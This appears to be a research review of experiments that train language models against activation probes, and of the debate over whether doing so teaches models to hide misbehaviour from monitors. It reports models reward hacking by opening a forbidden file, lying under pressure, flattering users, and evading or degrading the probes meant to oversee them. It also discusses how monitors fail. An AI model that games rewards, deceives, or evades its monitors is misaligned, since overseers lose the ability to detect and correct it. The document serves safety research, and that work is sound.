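The table shows harmfulness on 40 prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoints. In the "started" columns, an attacker has begun the model's answer with a compliant phrase.

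| Training | Mistral | Mistral, started | Llama | Llama, started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Retrained probe | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Updated set of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

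Refitting the probe made far more difference than any other choice. The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable, since the Llama model trained against a single updated probe scored 0.22 here but 0.35 in another evaluation on the same 40 prompts. On Mistral, sets of 1 to 64 probes gave largely overlapping trade-offs between safety and ability, so it isn't clear that a developer needs more than one.

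All these checkpoints kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. But Llama's accuracy at following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with either kind of updated probe, while its maths score held steady or improved.

### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, Libon and colleagues fitted probes to lies that models told when instructed to, and applied the loss at 16 layers. They tested the result on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with the set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

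In one test, the prompt called for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen model invented suppressed documents and whistleblowers, even though it affirmed that the animal was real when asked directly. The trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

Training on instructed lies helped with pressured ones, which is encouraging because deception probes often fail on new kinds of lie. It helped even though a probe fitted to the original Qwen model's activations on instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK, compared with 0.99 on lies like those in its training data. But the gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 MASK prompts as in their reported results.

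### Compared with DPO and steering

Libon and colleagues compared methods on Mistral using the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers for each, in datasets of 500 to 5,000 pairs. Training against updated probes gave a better trade-off between safety and ability than DPO on the smaller datasets, and about the same trade-off at 5,000 pairs. Two methods that steer the model as it generates text did worse at every dataset size.

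The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probe, because DPO learned from fixed answers while the probe scored answers the model had just written. Fresh answers might have helped DPO too. The ranking also depended on the attack. When an attacker optimised a string of text to add to the prompt, the Llama model trained with DPO on 750 pairs was the safest, at 0.03, against 0.07 for the updated set and 0.13 for the single probe. But the same DPO model had no protection when the attacker wrote the start of its answer.

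### What the models wrote instead

At the chosen checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts, so a low harmfulness score did not usually mean that the model had politely declined. Libon and colleagues used simple rules to pick out broken text, then used GPT-5-mini to classify the remaining answers.

Many answers reinterpreted the request. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an especially flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a program made of plausible settings and functions that couldn't do what the user wanted. Some opened with enthusiasm for a harmful topic before turning to safe advice. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted. For example, one reply to a request for a strategy on fake customer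 reviews was a list of bare numbers that stopped at 61. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract on the same three regimes, calls such reinterpretations soft refusals, though that term is too generous for some of these answers.

The responses vary because the loss is zero whenever every token scores −1 or less and the model hasn't changed on harmless exchanges. A clear refusal meets that condition, but a recipe or a list of numbers can too. DPO gives the model an answer to imitate, while the probe only marks a region of activation space to leave, and gradient descent leaves it by the smallest change available. An explicit refusal probably required a larger change for these two models, since one had never learned to refuse and the other had lost the ability.

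The honesty runs support this reading. Their answers stayed coherent and relevant, and the model already had a good alternative to lying, because it told the truth when nobody pressed it to lie. A developer could probably get cleaner results on harmfulness by first using a few examples to teach the model to refuse, but Libon and colleagues didn't test that.

Training degraded responses to harmless requests much less. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, the trained models refused at most 6%. The test only counts refusals, so it would not detect a model that misreads a safe question and answers a different one.

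### Later fine-tuning removes the gain

The models trained against updated probes resisted an attack that removes the refusal direction. The attack raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed theirs by no more than 0.07. They hardly used refusals, so there was little for the attack to remove.

Four of the Llama checkpoints lost their safety when Libon and colleagues put them through ordinary fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained against the updated set. The ordinary Llama model, which had conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that further training overwrites the small set of weights that the probe loss changed, though they haven't tested this. Until someone finds a fix, a developer would have to apply the probe loss last, or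 repeat it after every later round of fine-tuning.

### Can a probe still read the property?

A common objection to this kind of training is that it spoils the probe as a monitor. Libon and colleagues therefore fitted new linear probes to the finished models:

| Trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
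| Updated set of 16 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These AUROCs are from the best layer, and they barely changed. The refit probe in Wehner and Fritz's supervised experiment on toxicity had also remained accurate. The result was similar on most other data. Across three other kinds of data for each model, the largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91, for Mistral's set of probes on the fine-tuning prompts. On MASK, where the original model's AUROC was only 0.73, it fell to 0.72 and 0.69.

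This is good evidence that training didn't erase the property, but it is a weaker test than it looks. Refit probes did just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, which were still harmful, so a probe's ability to read the property doesn't show that behaviour improved. The trained model also hadn't written some of the answers in the test data. A model can clearly distinguish harmful from harmless text by other authors in its activations, and a probe for that distinction may still miss the unusual cases in which the model itself misbehaves. A text-only classifier might also separate many of these answers. The word "bomb" is harmless in the fajita recipe and others like it, but a refit probe gave it the highest score in one of them.

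### The old probe fails even when a new one works

The tests above all used new probes. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and also checked the probe fitted before training. They compared the probe loss with a reward computed from a difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy of the original model. Each table cell gives the result for Mistral first, then Llama.

| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
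|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Updated probe in the loss | 0.21, 0.30 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from the frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

After training with the probe loss, the original probe performed close to chance on Llama and not much better on Mistral, while refit probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates instead of 50, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refit probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

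The direct gradient seems to be responsible, since the same probe used only as a reward kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers added the hinge on the model's own activations to a training method that had left the original probe mostly intact, that probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each result comes from a single run, but the results are consistent.

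So a developer can still monitor the model by refitting the probes, but the original probes fail without warning. Using an original probe from a different layer wouldn't have helped much, because these probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, even though the loss was applied at layer 19.

The reward was less likely to damage the monitor and reduced harmfulness further, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. It doesn't specify a good answer either. After long training, the rewarded models produced moralising essays or repeated the same refusal, which scored as harmless.

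A second experiment by Fel and colleagues shows that the original probe can fail even when the behaviour is fixed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on number puzzles. The target number was in a file that the model was told not to open. Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model was opening the file in every attempt. Penalising a probe's score stopped this almost completely, with or without a direct gradient, and by the end the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. With the direct gradient, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, while in the other versions it ended between 0.87 and 0.90. Refit probes reached at least 0.97 throughout. Since the direct gradient brought no clear benefit here, a developer with a working reward has little reason to add it.

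### Penalising what the model relies on

A developer may want a model to recognise a property without acting on it. A model that chooses between two answers, for instance, should be able to notice that one of them flatters the user, as long as it doesn't prefer that answer for the flattery. Fel and colleagues built a loss term for this purpose:

penalty = ((g·v) × (h·v))²

Here v is the direction for the property, and h·v is how strongly the activation h shows it. The gradient of the model's preference with respect to h is g, so g·v is how much the preference depends on the property. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (4, 2) and g = (2, 1), then h·v is 4, g·v is 2, and the penalty is 64. If training changes g to (2, −1.5), g·v becomes 0 and the penalty disappears, but h·v is still 4, so a probe can read the property as well as before.

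They tried this on the OLMo 3 preference data that had made a model more sycophantic even after filtering. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on other benchmarks. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refit probe had a perfect AUROC.

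The penalty is also zero when h·v is zero, so training can minimize it by removing the property from the activations. Something similar happened in image classifiers trained to ignore the background behind a bird. Several penalties made the classifier much more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings, but afterward neither the original probe nor a refit one could detect the background. A developer who wants to keep the probe as a monitor has to check whether training has removed the property.

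### Stronger pressure and larger models

In all of these language-model experiments, the model could lower the probe's score by behaving better. That option was missing in *toy model of activation obfuscation*, which trained a small artificial network that had to keep using the penalised feature to do its task. A linear probe refit at the trained layer then reached an AUROC of only 0.62, although probes at later layers could still detect the feature. This result doesn't give a failure rate for language models, but it suggests that the reassuring results depend on the model being able to do its task without the penalised behaviour. The obvious next test would be a reward that the model can only earn by misbehaving.

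The ETH Zurich and Tübingen runs were also short, with 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and changed the models only through LoRA. Their largest model had 14 billion weights. Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, tested models of up to 32 billion. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire's test models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. Larger models might equally give training more ways to lower a probe's score, and no results so far settle the question.

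## Whether model internals should be used in training

Many AI safety researchers would object to training a frontier model on probe scores even if every small experiment had gone well. The objection's usual name comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 post *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026). Developers can use techniques such as probes to examine how a model produces its output. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on the output, because developers need these techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

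The argument intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published a plan to guide training with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, Satya Benson described the plan as an apparent case of the forbidden technique. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda defends researching these methods but doesn't claim to know whether using them on frontier models would be good on balance. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether the research would lead to use.

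### The probe as a held-out test

The critics want to keep probes out of training for the same reason that researchers keep test questions out of it.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 trained models are deceptive. A probe that was not used in training flags 18 of the 20 deceptive models (90%) and 4 of the 80 honest ones (5%). Of the 78 models that pass, 2 (2.6%) are deceptive. Suppose the developer instead trains all 100 models against the probe, which makes half of the deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade the probe. All 100 models now pass, and 10 (10%) are deceptive. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but the developer can no longer use the probe to identify those that remain.

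Holding the probe out of training gives the better result here because the probe detects deceptive models well. If it caught only 30% of them, 14 of the 90 models that passed would be deceptive, or 16%, and training against the probe might be the better choice (though training against such a weak probe might also make fewer models honest). Nanda doubts that a good enough probe exists. In February 2026, he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and thought that developers were experimenting with interpretability in their safety reports but not relying on it.

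That reply has since become weaker. Developers can also monitor a model by reading its outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that reading this text may be becoming less reliable. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a model's text reveals less, developers lose more when training makes a probe unreliable.

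### All training uses a proxy

Nanda's main argument in favor is that developers always train on imperfect proxies for what they want, such as human ratings for good answers or passed tests for working code. Models exploit both, yet few people want to forbid training on outputs. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently, and thinks whether to train on them depends on facts that nobody had yet established.

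Using activations in training might also let a developer reward a model's reasons for acting, which outputs may not reveal. Two models may give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other because it has worked out that it is being tested. A reward based on the answer would be the same for both. If a probe could tell them apart, the developer could reward acting well for the right reason. The closest result so far is probably from Fel and colleagues, who penalized how much a model's preference depends on flattery. This reduced sycophancy and left flattery readable from the activations.

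A commenter on Nanda's essay rejected the comparison with other proxies. After training on behaviour, a developer can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, which come earlier in the causal chain. A developer who has trained on the activations and no longer sees bad behaviour has nothing earlier to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also still work after the model is trained against a probe for another.

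I find this reply convincing against a blanket ban, but it doesn't license any particular training run.

 Before relying on it, a developer would have to show that the second tool still works on the model in question.

### Who has to prove what

The same commenter expected developers to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it teaches models to hide things. The commenter cited training against the chain of thought as a precedent. Anthropic had at first done this, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that it can make models conceal their reasoning. On this view, developers would immediately adopt a probe penalty that seemed to stop reward hacking, with no independent detector to check it.

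Nanda thought that demonstrating the harm would be easy, and he would give the job to a junior researcher. But a demonstration would persuade developers only if it showed that the method had failed at its task or broken a tool they needed. Showing this was simple for the chain of thought, because anyone can read it. At the time, Nanda thought probes for misuse were the only important use of internals that anyone had demonstrated.

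*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes rules instead of a ban. A company that trains a model on interpretability techniques would have to run its safety tests on the version from before that training, and offer that version to the public on the same terms. The paper reasons from natural selection that each round of training removes the bad behaviours the technique detects and further training produces new ones, so after many rounds the ones that remain are those it misses. The rules would preserve a model without this training for comparison, but testing that model can't reveal a fault that appeared only in the new one. The rules also assume that this training comes last. If it runs alongside other training, there is no earlier version with the same abilities.

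### Gradients or rewards

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward way of using model internals in training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what people want, while a separate process updates what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly distort the beliefs it depends on. However, if a deceptive plan that escapes the detector happens to arise, the reward still makes it more common.

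Language models don't have this separation between beliefs and desires. A reward changes the same weights that produce the activations, even when no gradient passes through the probe. Commenters suggested gradient routing, which restricts a training signal to chosen weights, but it's unclear whether any weights hold a model's desires but not its beliefs. Goodfire's frozen copy is a simpler partial solution.

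Nanda was more worried about gradients through the probe than about rewards. Another participant expected rewards to be worse, arguing that a gradient would break only the probe it passes through, while reinforcement learning would teach the model to evade many probes at once. The experiments so far support Nanda's view. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle task, the original probe lost far more accuracy with a direct gradient than without one, and refit probes worked in both cases.

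### Frozen or updated probes

Nanda expected the most harm from refitting a probe repeatedly during training, for example every 100 steps. Training against a frozen probe might break that probe, but a developer could probably fit another afterwards. Repeated refitting would push the model towards activations that no probe could read. Nanda conceded that refitting would probably make the method work better.

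One commenter set out three possible outcomes: the model improves, its activations change but a refit probe still works, or they change so much that refitting fails. The commenter argued that if refitting has worked once, it will most likely work again after further training. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure against the activations being readable at all. The commenter proposed recomputing the probe at every step and letting the gradient pass through the calculation, so that the probe follows any change in the activations. With a difference-of-means probe, however, training could lower a high score by moving the two averages together, which would make the property unreadable.

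Seven months later, Libon and colleagues found that updated probes made models much safer than frozen probes did, as Nanda had predicted. But refit probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before, which Nanda had not expected. These runs took at most 50 steps, and Nanda was concerned about pressure that builds up, so much longer runs could still confirm that concern.

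### Safety or capability goals

Nanda guesses that using internals in training to improve abilities would damage audits less than using them for safety. A probe might discourage code full of unnecessary error handling, or help a model adapt to a user's language and culture. Auditors don't depend on probes for either of these, but they do for detecting deception, which a safety team would most like to train against.

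Reward hacking belongs to both categories, and Nanda worried that training against it might weaken deception detectors. There is some support for this, because the scores of Wong and colleagues' deception probe drifted when they used it to penalise reward hacking. But they measured the drift on programming answers, and it's still unknown whether such a probe also gets worse at detecting ordinary lies.

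### Goodfire's principle of not fighting gradient descent

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes a way to choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose that the training text solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on it gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder and calculates how much each is involved in the update:

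contribution of feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ·g)

Here aᵢ is the feature's strength at a token, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. If the pirate feature has strengths 2 and 1 at two tokens, and dᵢ·g is 3 and 4 at those tokens, its contribution is (2×3 + 1×4) / 2 = 5. In the real example, the update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths.

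According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate component from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that removing misalignment directions from the weight gradient barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Goodfire's principle is to give gradient descent an acceptable alternative rather than oppose what the model learns from the data. Like concept ablation and preventative steering, which Goodfire cites as inspirations, this approach works only if such an alternative exists.

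Critics also object that a developer can filter only the parts of an update that it can identify, so the unwanted learning may move into the rest. Goodfire acknowledges that its tools mostly assume features are linear, that a feature's meaning can drift during training, and that current methods control only fairly simple behaviours. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, the company accepted that these methods probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

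Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test stays held out. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slow, compute-intensive ones, such as activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another candidate for testing, a method that translates an activation into a text description and checks the description by reconstructing the activation from it.

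In the invented example, training against the first probe left 10 deceptive models in 100. If an independent second tool also catches 90% of deceptive models and flags 5% of honest ones, only about 1% of the models that pass it are deceptive. If learning to evade the first probe also helps models evade the second tool, and it catches only 30% of deceptive models, about 8% of those that pass are deceptive. Goodfire recognises the risk that tools may fail together if they share assumptions about how networks store information. If the developer kept both tools out of training and their errors were independent, only about 0.3% of the models that pass both would be deceptive, but the developer would have to discard 28 models instead of about 14.

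### How hard it would be to build

Nanda found the engineering difficulties somewhat reassuring. Frontier developers have highly optimised training systems, and Nanda expected them to add probes only for a large gain. A developer would have to run the probe while the model writes, or process every answer a second time to recover its activations. Refitting the probe during training would add an unusual operation.

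Other participants thought the engineering difficulty was exaggerated. One estimated that the changes would take a few days and carry little risk, since a probe uses almost no memory or computation. He or she didn't think refitting the probe would be much harder. Nanda conceded that using a probe only as a reward would be "fairly annoying" rather than very annoying. Google and OpenAI now run probes on their models' traffic, so at least some of the necessary infrastructure exists. Engineering difficulty therefore looks like a poor long-term safeguard.

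Reward models, which also came up in the discussion, typically end in a linear layer that turns the last activation into a score. That layer is a linear probe on the final residual stream, and developers have trained on such scores for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, as Goodfire's frozen copy does. Its record is encouraging for that design but provides little evidence about probes on the model being trained.

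### What the laboratories do

The laboratories' documents from late 2026 describe probes mainly as monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring, which are activation probes, a model that reviews transcripts, and two stages of automated investigation. The post also has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, which helps to catch what they miss. For frontier reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewing model. The article attributes this to the probes' "sensitivity", which could mean they miss too much or raise too many false alarms.

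Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants to use interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment and to investigate its causes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. Goodfire has moved in this direction too, and its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes as real-time detectors. Critics had feared that the company would sell frontier developers ways to train on internals, while Nanda doubted that so few potential customers would pay much for work they could reproduce. In November 2026, OpenAI did bring in Goodfire's researchers, but as independent assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that their main task is to monitor and debug training runs.

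Monitoring can also put pressure on a probe. If a developer stops a run after an alarm, changes something and tries again, it ends up keeping a model that didn't set off the alarm. This pressure is much weaker than when the probe is used in training. Choosing one run out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the probe, while a penalty on a million answers, each flagged or not flagged, could convey up to a million bits. Finding and fixing the cause of an alarm puts less pressure on the probe than making small changes until the alarm stops.
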